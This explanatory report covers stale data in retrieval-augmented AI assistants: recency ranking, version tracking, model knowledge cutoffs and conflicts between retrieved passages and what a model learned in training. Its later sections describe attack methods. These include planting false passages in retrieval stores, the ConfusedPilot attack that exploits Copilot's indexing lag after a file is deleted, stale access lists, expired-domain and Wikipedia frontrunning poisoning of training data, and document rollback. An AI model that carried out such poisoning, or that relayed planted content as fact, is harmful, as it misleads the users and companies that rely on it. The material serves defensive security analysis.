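The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the newer passage last, answering 70% correctly compared with 42% when it came first. A company that sorts passages by date therefore has to test the order with its own model, and again when it changes models.

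Sometimes a model gave a harmful answer even though it could recognise the information as outdated, so telling a model to check dates is only a partial remedy.

These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The outdated documents in HoH are also earlier versions of the same articles, so they may be more similar to the current versions than a company's old documents are to its new ones. But the questions concern changes that Llama 3.1 could not have learned in training, because its training data ended in December 2023. In that respect, they are a reasonable substitute for questions about a company's private rules.

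A more recent experiment suggests that better models don't remove the problem. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. It gave each model one outdated document per question and counted only the questions the model had answered correctly by itself. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

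Such figures depend heavily on the prompt. With a neutral heading on the medical documents and no instruction to follow them, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised the losses to 66% and 75%. Companies often use such instructions to discourage a model from making things up, but they make the quality of the store matter even more.

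### Adding age to the score

An obvious remedy is to give newer passages a higher score. Suppose finance rewrote the payment policy when it lowered the limit, so the new passage matches the question slightly less well. The old passage has a similarity of 0.86 and is 400 days old. The new one has a similarity of 0.83 and is 10 days old. Similarity alone picks the old passage. A score that also includes age could be

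score = 0.9 × similarity + 0.1 × 0.5^(age/365)

The last factor is 1 for a brand-new passage and halves every 365 days, a period known as the half-life.

| Passage | Similarity part | Age part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.774 | 0.1 × 0.468 = 0.047 | 0.821 |
| New policy | 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.747 | 0.1 × 0.981 = 0.098 | 0.845 |

The new policy now ranks first, and would at any similarity above about 0.80. The age part of the score adds at most 0.1, so a new canteen menu still can't outrank the policy.

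Some systems multiply similarity by freshness instead. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) describes addition as a mild preference for recent items and multiplication as a much stricter one. In the payment example, multiplication would give the old policy a score of 0.40 and the new one 0.81. Developers also choose very different half-lives. According to the paper, the AI agent OpenClaw uses 30 days, while the search software Qdrant lets users set their own timescale.

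Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested a score of the same form on 4,500 descriptions of software flaws. Grofsky used five questions, each about the latest flaws of a certain type, and checked whether the newest relevant description ranked in the top ten. It never did when the ranking used similarity alone. With a weight of 0.3 on age and a half-life of 14 days, it did for two of the questions. A weight of 0.7 raised this to three but also brought in more irrelevant results.

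Five questions are too few to recommend a particular setting, but for four of them, the newest relevant description wasn't among the 50 most similar. Many systems collect candidates by similarity and rerank only those, so they would drop the newest item before considering its age. The age score helped here only because Grofsky applied it to the whole collection.

Age-weighting can also push the current answer out of the top results along with the old one. Without it, the HoH search engine had a current document in its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With an age penalty, these figures fell to 70% and 50%. One likely reason is that newer documents on other subjects moved ahead of the right one. MRAG, a more elaborate method, cut both more sharply. In a test of passages with one embedding model, it reduced outdated passages in the top five from 55% to 6% and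 current ones from 73% to 32%.

Ahmed and colleagues found a smaller but more useful effect from a reranker that combined similarity with recency. When dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make the reranker rank the outdated document higher.

Documents can get wrong dates by accident. If the company moves its files to a new drive and the loader records the day of the move, the 400-day-old policy will look new. Its score rises to 0.874, above the actual new policy's 0.845. An attacker can raise a document's score in the same way by forging a recent date.

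### When the newest document is the wrong one

Many documents remain in force for years, but a preference for recent ones treats them as outdated. Suppose the company's rule on parental leave is five years old and still valid, with a similarity of 0.88 to an employee's question. A ten-day-old newsletter that mentions parental leave in passing has a similarity of 0.80. The age-weighted score is 0.795 for the rule and 0.818 for the newsletter, so the newsletter ranks first. Multiplying similarity by the age weight would reduce the rule's score much further, to about 0.03.

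An and colleagues measured this trade-off with TempRALM, a method that adds a time score to the similarity score. It raised the average ranking score from 0.62 to 0.78 on facts that had changed, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.40 on facts that hadn't. The test was harsh because the passages about unchanged facts had randomly assigned dates, although dates reset by a file move would be nearly as meaningless.

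The researchers got a better balance by searching for good instructions for an instruction-following reranker. The instruction that worked best for facts that change raised the score on those facts to 0.79 and lowered it only to 0.59 on unchanged ones. A reranker that reads the question can, in principle, ignore dates when they don't matter, while a fixed formula applies the same penalty to every question.

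A longer half-life would protect the parental-leave rule but weaken the penalty on the old payment limit. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) proposes different shelf lives for different kinds of fact. In its medical example, a patient's old and new cancer treatments are equally similar to a question about current status. Treatments have a shelf life of 98 days, while a genetic test result in the same patient's record should stay useful for much longer. A company could likewise give price lists a short shelf life and contracts a long one.

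Shelf lives are still guesses about when a document will expire, and for many rules someone already knows the exact date. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, therefore score a passage by whether its rule was in force at the time the question concerns. If a rule applies from date *s* to date *e* and the question is about date *t*, the main part of their time measure is

distance = 0 if *t* lies between *s* and *e*, and otherwise the number of days from *t* to the nearer of the two

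Suppose the new payment limit took effect 10 days ago, and an auditor asks which limit applied to an invoice paid 21 days ago. The old limit was in force that day, so its distance is 0. The new limit began 11 days later, so its distance is 11. This measure correctly favours the old limit, whereas the age-weighted score would favour the new one.

The same approach handles a rule that finance publishes today but that takes effect next month. Age-weighting would rank it higher immediately, so staff would follow it too early. The approach can also handle exceptions for particular groups. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules, so their right answer is in a document that newer versions have replaced for everyone else.

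The reranking method improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. The test questions and documents were synthetic and always included the necessary dates, which real company documents often lack. Like other rerankers, the method can't recover a passage that the initial search missed.

### Recording versions and end dates

Dates don't always identify the right version. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that the documentation for Python 3.6.15 is newer than the documentation for Python 3.8.10, because the developers maintained both lines at once. Sorting by date, newest first, would put the lower version number at the top. A company has the same problem if two subsidiaries revise their own copies of a policy at different times.

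The VersionRAG system records which document and version each passage belongs to and the order of the versions. It also compares neighbouring versions and stores the differences. This helps answer questions such as when a payment limit changed, because the old and new policies give different figures and may not mention the change.

Ordinary RAG correctly answered between 34% and 58% of 869 questions about software documentation, depending on which of four language models it used, and VersionRAG answered between 84% and 94%. On 547 questions about amended British laws, ordinary RAG scored 21% to 26% and VersionRAG 68% to 75%. Most of the questions were designed to depend on which version of a document was used, so the gain on everyday questions would probably be smaller.

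Much of the improvement came from a filter that worked out which document and version a question concerned, then searched only those passages. A company could add this simple step to an existing store. With one of the models, ordinary RAG answered 40.5% of the software questions correctly. The filter raised this to 85.5%, and the full system reached 94.4%. An employee may ask for "the limit" without naming a version, so the company also has to record which version is current.

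When both versions reach the model, it helps to state plainly when the old one stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document twice, once with a date on which its advice was still valid and once with a later date. Dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when this end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less.

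The models in this test chose between two given answers, which is easier than writing one from a prompt full of passages. But the change is easy to try. When finance replaces the payment policy, the indexing job can add "applied until 28 February" to every passage of the old policy, including the one on page four that gives the $10,000 figure.

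## Outdated knowledge inside the model

A company can put an end date on every old policy in its document store and still get an outdated figure like "$10,000" from its assistant, because the model may have learned that figure in training. Updating the store doesn't change the model's weights. Even when the assistant retrieves a current passage, the model sometimes answers from what it learned in training instead.

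### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. One date is often not enough to describe how current a model's knowledge is, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but Anthropic describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so data that ends in July contains little about June.

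The cutoff can also vary by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) tested how well models predict successive versions of the same source, and found that the version a model predicted best often had a very different date from its reported cutoff. Deduplication leaves old copies in the training data, and new web crawls pick up many old pages. A model with an advertised cutoff in 2023 could therefore answer a tax question with the 2022 rules.

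*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's performance declined somewhat after February 2023 and sharply after December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. The performance of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B declined after September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff instead of testing it can mislead, since GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021.

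A model can give an old answer even when it has learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines this in four small open-weight models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder. When a model had learned both names but gave the old one, putting a date before the question produced the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

### A second, private cutoff

Fine-tuning on company data creates another cutoff, which no vendor publishes. Suppose a vendor's model has a cutoff of January 2026, and a company fine-tunes it on help-desk replies that end in June 2025. Management lowers the payment limit in September 2025. The model may then describe public events from that autumn correctly but give the old limit. If the company later fine-tunes a newer model on the same replies, the cutoff for company data will still be June 2025, even though the model's public knowledge is more recent.

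Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the repeated declines they found in several models may reflect separate phases of training. A company's fine-tuning adds another phase with its own end date. The study supports this only indirectly, because it examined vendors' models rather than ones that companies had fine-tuned. A company can find the end date of its fine-tuning only if it kept the dates of its training examples.

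An outdated answer may give no sign that it is outdated. The same researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds, and its answer did not mention that they might be out of date.

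### Teaching the model new facts

Fine-tuning a model again on new facts can update its knowledge, but it can also make the model hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the training examples contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned.

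Later work has confirmed the problem and partly explained it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts the models could already recall and 8,000 they couldn't. They tested the models on other facts that the models could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. When the training set contained only facts the models could already recall, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop rather than fine-tuning itself.

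The damage came mainly from facts that resemble each other. A model taught about invented places with city-like names began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Using random identifiers instead of names caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts. A company's data probably contains both kinds, since suppliers have ordinary names and invoices have codes.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with a method called self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after a first round of training on known facts, then trained it further to reduce

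*L* = *L*(new examples) + λ · *L*(difference from the saved copy)

The second term penalises the model for changing its predictions more than the new examples require, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, the model still learned almost as many new facts. Repeating old facts during training is simpler but helps less. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that it only partly prevents the model from forgetting them.

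These results suggest that fine-tuning on new facts is less risky than it seemed in 2024, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters. But Kaplan and colleagues taught the models facts that were entirely new to them. A company that lowers its payment limit has to replace a fact the model already holds, which may well be harder.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights just enough to alter a chosen fact, which takes much less compute than retraining. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) applies it to code, where models often recommend deprecated functions, which a library's developers are phasing out. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that makes the model favour a replacement function specified in advance. The paper itself explores unlearning, which targets the outdated knowledge. A third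 option is to correct the model's output as it is generated, but this adds delay and leaves the old knowledge in the weights.

Someone has to know which facts are outdated before editing them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* reports that automatic methods for finding such cases scored between 0.47 and 0.66, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. An edit may also fail to change answers that depend on the edited fact. A model edited to give the limit as $2,000 might still answer that a $6,000 invoice needs only one approval. Editing also requires access to the weights. A company that knows the new limit can usually put it in the prompt instead, so editing makes most sense for a model that has to work without retrieval.

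### When a passage contradicts the model

Supplying the new fact in the prompt works only if the model follows it. In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer only 4.1% of the time when the passage was right, but it also adopted the passage's wrong answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right.

Newer models can adopt false answers from the context even more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books, and added a sentence to each stating a false answer. In a second test, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third, with 100 questions, the model was told in the prompt to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

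| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time, so the instruction mattered more than the choice of model.

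How well a model knows a fact also affects how readily it abandons its answer. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best-known. A vendor's model was not trained on a company's payment limit, so it will probably follow whatever passage it gets. Fine-tuning it on many replies that mention $10,000 could make it more resistant to passages that give a different figure, including the correction.

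These were artificial conditions, with one false sentence and no other passages. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so there was often no correct answer for the false sentence to replace.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used longer passages and found that instructions were less effective. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate if the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. The plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible. The model also made the opposite error, relying on its own knowledge when told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage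 made an implausible claim than if the passage agreed with what it had learned.

A model's size and the wording of the prompt can also make it rely more on outdated knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open-weight models on false statements, such as a wrong capital city. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had learned. Changing only the wording, for instance from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course", could change how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. A company that tests its assistant with one phrasing may therefore learn little about how it will respond to another.

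*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) notes that when a prompt contains evidence both for and against what a model learned, models, especially larger ones, tend to answer from their training. If a company has fine-tuned its model on the old payment limit and the retriever fetches both policies, the model will therefore tend to favor the old limit. Removing the old policy from the store would help even if the new one already ranks first.

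### Trusting the passage or the model

A model must sometimes trust retrieved passages over its training to correct outdated knowledge, but if it always does so, it is easy to poison. Suppose that 100 retrieved passages contradict what a model learned, 95 because the facts have changed and 5 because someone planted a false answer. The table compares four ways of responding, two of which use rates from *ClashEval*. The last column is based on the assumption that accepting a planted answer does ten times as much harm as missing an update.

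| Behaviour | Updates missed | Planted answers accepted | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the passage | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Never follow the passage | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-4o's rates | 9.2 | 3.0 | 12 | 40 |
| Claude Opus's rates (2024) | 9.4 | 1.6 | 11 | 25 |

The people responsible for an assistant's accuracy and those responsible for its security can both be right to want different behavior from it. If the people maintaining accuracy count every error equally, they should want the assistant to follow every retrieved passage. The security team expects planted answers to do far more harm than other errors, so it should prefer a model that resists some passages.

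The last two rows show that the trade-off isn't fixed. Claude Opus accepted correct passages about as often as GPT-4o did but accepted only about half as many false ones. It could reject more false passages because they conflicted with information from its training. A model usually has no such information about a private payment limit, so it lacks this protection against a false one.

A skilled attacker can also exploit the model's tendency to accept updates, as CorruptRAG does. Korn found that in three of the four system designs, most of CorruptRAG's advantage over a plain false passage came from the effect of its wording on the model after retrieval, rather than from better retrieval.

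### Outdated functions in code

Software libraries change constantly, so coding assistants are a good test of outdated knowledge when there is no attacker. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models used deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries. This usually causes a warning or a program failure, which is a reliability problem, but it can become a security problem if the library's developers deprecated the function because it was unsafe.

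Ashik and colleagues tested whether giving models the updated information solves this problem. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and gave them to 11 models with earlier training cutoffs. With only a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 75% of their answers, and the code ran in 43% of those answers. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 more percentage points.

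The models had the most trouble with functions that kept their name but changed in some detail. Even with documentation, only 58% of the adopted changes ran. The payment rule is similar, since it kept its name but its figure changed. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

### Library versions with known flaws

The security consequences are clearer when a model chooses which version of a library to install. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They prompted the models to put a version number beside each library, then looked up each version in a database of known vulnerabilities.

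Depending on the model, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the tasks included at least one software version with a known vulnerability. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. For example, version 41.0.3 of a widely used encryption library installs without error but has seven known vulnerabilities.

A late cutoff didn't prevent this. For each model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its cutoff. Each model's typical choice was a version 9 to 31 months older than its cutoff, and the model with the most recent cutoff had the longest lag. Wang and colleagues attribute this to older versions appearing in far more tutorials and project files than new ones. The models also made similar choices. For Requests, a library for web connections, 75% of the version numbers they gave were the same release.

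The rates somewhat overstate the effect of old knowledge. When a model named no version, the researchers assumed the newest release, and some of those releases had known flaws too. This probably explains why the most common vulnerable entry was a very recent version of Django, a web framework. The assumption had less effect on the figure for GPT-5.4, which named a version for 95% of the libraries it used and had 46.2% of its tasks affected. The researchers also chose only tasks involving libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a flaw in a library doesn't always make the program that uses it exploitable.

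Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 46.2% to 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving them a list of the safest available versions cut the rates to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some exposure remained because a few libraries had no safe version and the models added libraries that weren't on the list. In this case, a model that follows the supplied text is safer than one that relies on its training, provided nobody has tampered with the list.

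### Advice about vulnerabilities

Security teams also ask models about vulnerabilities, and vulnerability records change too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* that more than 30,000 of the over 200,000 vulnerabilities found in the past decade have had their records changed. A team that relies on an old record might keep using an affected software version that the record didn't yet list.

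Zhou and colleagues tested models on revised records of high-severity flaws and scored their answers for correctness from 0 to 1. Without retrieval or special instructions, five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored between 0.29 and 0.36. Basic retrieval didn't help GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.28, because the system almost never found the right record. Records with neighbouring identification numbers often have similar text, so similarity search confuses them. A system that kept each record together and gave more weight to keyword matching raised the score to 0.83.

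The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller models to prefer the revised records to the old ones. These models scored 0.26 and 0.24 without retrieval, and 0.83 and 0.88 with the improved retrieval, so nearly all of the gain came from finding the current record.

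## When outdated data gives an attacker an opening

Outdated data can do damage by accident, but an attacker who knows that a data store lags behind its sources can also exploit the lag. Researchers have demonstrated several ways to do this, some of them on a commercial product, though there is little public evidence that criminals have done so.

### Deleted documents that still shape answers

An employee who plants a false document risks a colleague opening it and seeing who wrote it. Deleting the file reduces that risk, but the attack still works if the assistant keeps using its own copy for a while. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ConfusedPilot* on Microsoft 365 Copilot, with documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. In their scenario, a saleswoman saves a false sales report, waits until Copilot has indexed it and then deletes it. When the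 sales director asks about sales, Copilot gives the false figures and a link that no longer works.

The same lag can expose secrets. Suppose someone shares a confidential file with the wrong colleague and stops sharing it before the colleague opens it. If Copilot indexed the file in the meantime, the colleague may still be able to get its contents by asking Copilot.

The researchers measured the lag by repeating a question until the answer changed. Copilot kept using a deleted false report for about 42 seconds and a deleted confidential document for about 164 seconds. When they removed only the relevant text and kept the file, the delays were 74 and 183 seconds. Copilot was searching an index that it updated periodically, and its final compliance check didn't test whether the source still existed. These figures are for deletions, so they don't measure how long a wrongly shared file would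 stay available after its owner stopped sharing it.

A false report that survives only about a minute is of little use to an attacker who can't predict when the director will ask. But RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that a false figure can outlast the original file if someone pastes Copilot's answer into a new report. Copilot then indexes that report, which has an honest author and a working link.

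The delay can be much longer for data that Copilot gets from other systems through connectors. Microsoft warns that it may not detect a deletion immediately, and encourages administrators to schedule crawls, in which a connector rereads its source, less than 14 days apart. For one connector, Microsoft explains that a full crawl removes deleted items from the index, while an incremental crawl only updates changed items. Microsoft's *Full refresh of custom connectors datasource* (2025) describes a planned feature that would automatically remove deleted items during a full refresh of a customer-built connector. Without it, administrators have to send separate delete commands.

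### What remains after a successful deletion

The delete command generally works once somebody sends it. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five vector databases, which store and search embeddings. The deleted record disappeared from the search results in all 270 trials.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record continues to influence later searches, but their evidence is weak. The results changed more when they deleted the target record than when they deleted a similar one. However, the target had ranked first, while the other record was outside the top five. Deleting the target would therefore have brought a new record into the results even if the deletion left no trace.

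Traces of deleted records remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and recovered all 500 embeddings from its files. They then used a model that turns embeddings back into text. It recovered about a quarter of the people's names and 46% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which differ greatly from the model's training text.

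An attacker needs the database's files or a backup to exploit leftover embeddings, so an ordinary user of the assistant can't do it. Someone who steals those files will probably find plenty of live data too. Leftover embeddings matter most when a company has promised to erase something that an old backup still contains.

Some databases also hide deleted entries from the results but still compare them with each question during the search, according to *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026). As a result, the search can miss relevant live documents, but it doesn't return the deleted text.

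A deleted secret can also be inferred from other records that never state it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MemCut*, using assistants with long-term memory. They wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, along with ordinary messages from which a reader could infer each one. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. The researchers then deleted the messages that stated the secret, along with any summaries made from those messages.

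In a system that stores and retrieves single messages, the assistant still correctly answered 57–60% of questions about the secrets, down from 91–95%. When the researchers gave the model all the surviving related records directly, it recovered 85–99% of the secrets, depending on the model and the type of memory. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

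Zhang and colleagues deliberately made every secret deducible, so these figures measure how hard such secrets are to delete rather than how common they are. Company files contain similar clues to deleted information. After finance deletes the old payment policy, the $10,000 figure may remain in meeting minutes, training slides and dozens of emails, all of which the assistant may have indexed.

### Access that outlasts a job

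A retrieval store often copies a document's access list along with its text, and the system checks each user's identity against that copy. If the copy is out of date, the check can work correctly and still release the document to someone who is no longer allowed to read it.

Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* explains that access depends on permission data collected during indexing. It adds that if a company loads its own documents into the service, changes at the source have no effect until the company reloads or updates those documents. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a similar design for Amazon Bedrock, which works out a user's group memberships from the data it crawled.

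Suppose an employee moves from payroll to sales and loses access to the salary folder. Microsoft states that permission changes may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. During that time, the employee may be able to ask Copilot for salaries in a folder they can no longer open. This is a version of the confused deputy problem. The employee needs no technical skill and may know in advance when they will lose access.

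Some outdated permissions remain in effect until someone corrects them. *Copilot Connector Permissions*, from the document-management company Therefore, explains that permission changes usually take three to six hours to reach Copilot. But disabling a user in Therefore's own system doesn't change the permissions that Copilot uses, so an administrator also has to disable the account in Microsoft's user directory. If nobody does, a former contractor could keep access for months.

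The search company Mindbreeze reported in *SharePoint Online Connector does not process Role Updates correctly* (2021) that its index kept old access lists after an administrator reduced a role's privileges. Users could still see items in Mindbreeze's search that they could no longer open in SharePoint, even after an incremental crawl. Mindbreeze gave the flaw a medium severity score of 4.1 and issued a fix. The notice does not establish that anyone abused this access. It predates today's AI assistants, but an assistant built on such an index would have had the same problem.

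Vendors have since reduced the delay. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) describes a feature, now launched, that updates permissions more often than the full crawl does. By default, the full crawl runs about once a day for most connectors. Microsoft also offers a way to leave documents in SharePoint and fetch them under their current permissions, without a copied access list. It charges separately for this option.

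### Web addresses with a new owner

Many large training datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Anyone training on one must download the content themselves, perhaps years after the list was made. If a domain has expired by then, an attacker can buy it and put different content at the listed address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning because the people who made the list and the people who use it see different content.

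The researchers checked which domains had expired and how much they would cost to buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images. The table shows what share of the images in six datasets was on expired domains, and how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
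|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | At least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |

Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. But even a new dataset can be vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the URLs and some of the domains had expired in that time.

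An attack can succeed by changing a very small share of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. All the images they replaced were hosted on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended 60% of the time. When the goal was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

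The team also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, but served no images. They then searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone else had already carried out the attack and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner used it to show advertisements.

Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, frontrunning, for datasets built from regular copies of a website. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month. It copies them in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article will be copied. The attacker inserts a false statement just before then. Even if an editor removes it an hour later, it stays in the published copy permanently.

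The researchers combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors undo bad changes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier targets, with rates of up to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and acknowledged that Wikipedia would probably block a large-scale attack, but an attacker interested in only one article wouldn't need to work at that scale.

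Both attacks now appear in official guidance. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) recommend that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a fingerprint that changes if the item does. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard items that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning but also discards items whose changes are harmless. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so the check would have rejected the other 62%.

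A company's retrieval store could have the same weakness if it indexes outside websites. Suppose the assistant gets a supplier's bank details from the supplier's website, and the supplier goes out of business. A fraudster buys the expired domain and publishes a new account number. Once the company re-indexes the page, the assistant will treat the fraudster's number as current and from an approved source. Frequent re-indexing, the usual remedy for stale data, would make this happen sooner.

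This attack on a retrieval store is plausible but undocumented. However, Carlini and colleagues note that criminals already buy expired domains for other purposes, including domains that had belonged to defunct banks or hosted code used by other websites.

### Bringing back an old version

An attacker who can't forge a document may still be able to make a system use an old one. Software update systems have long faced this problem, because an old version of a program may contain flaws that attackers know how to exploit. The Update Framework, a project that designs protections for these systems, defines two such attacks in *Security*. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the computer has already received. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the same files, so the computer never detects that newer ones exist.

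Checking the publisher's digital signature doesn't stop either attack, because the publisher did sign the old files. The Update Framework adds two checks. To prevent rollback, the computer stores the highest version number it has received and rejects anything lower. To expose a freeze, the publisher's server regularly signs a short statement that identifies the current list of versions, and each signature expires. If the signature lasts one day, an attacker can hide an update for at most a day before the computer detects that the statement is overdue, though the attacker may still be able to block the update.

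Suppose version 7 of the payment policy sets the limit at $10,000 and version 8 sets it at $2,000. A dishonest employee could roll the policy back by restoring version 7 from a backup. They could also freeze it by cancelling the password that the indexing job uses, so that version 8 never reaches the store. In both cases, the assistant would quote version 7, which is a genuine policy with a genuine author.

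The version check would work for documents if the indexing job refused to replace version 8 with version 7. But the employee could get around it by saving the old policy under a new name, which the job would treat as a different document. Software publishers avoid this by specifying who may sign which files, and a company would similarly have to decide who may publish payment rules. It would also have to protect the version numbers, because if someone labels a false policy "version 900", the genuine version 9 will look like a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack.

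Expiring signatures are harder to apply. If every document needed a new signature each year, a valid five-year-old rule on parental leave would disappear whenever someone forgot to renew it. It is better to put the expiry date on the list of current versions. Finance's system could sign the list every night, and the assistant could warn users if the latest list was more than a day old. The parental-leave rule would remain valid because it was still on the list.

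Two differences limit the comparison. A computer usually needs only the newest version of a program, but an auditor may have good reason to ask for the old payment limit. The checks also detect only updates that someone has published. If nobody has edited an outdated policy, the list will still show version 7 as current every night.

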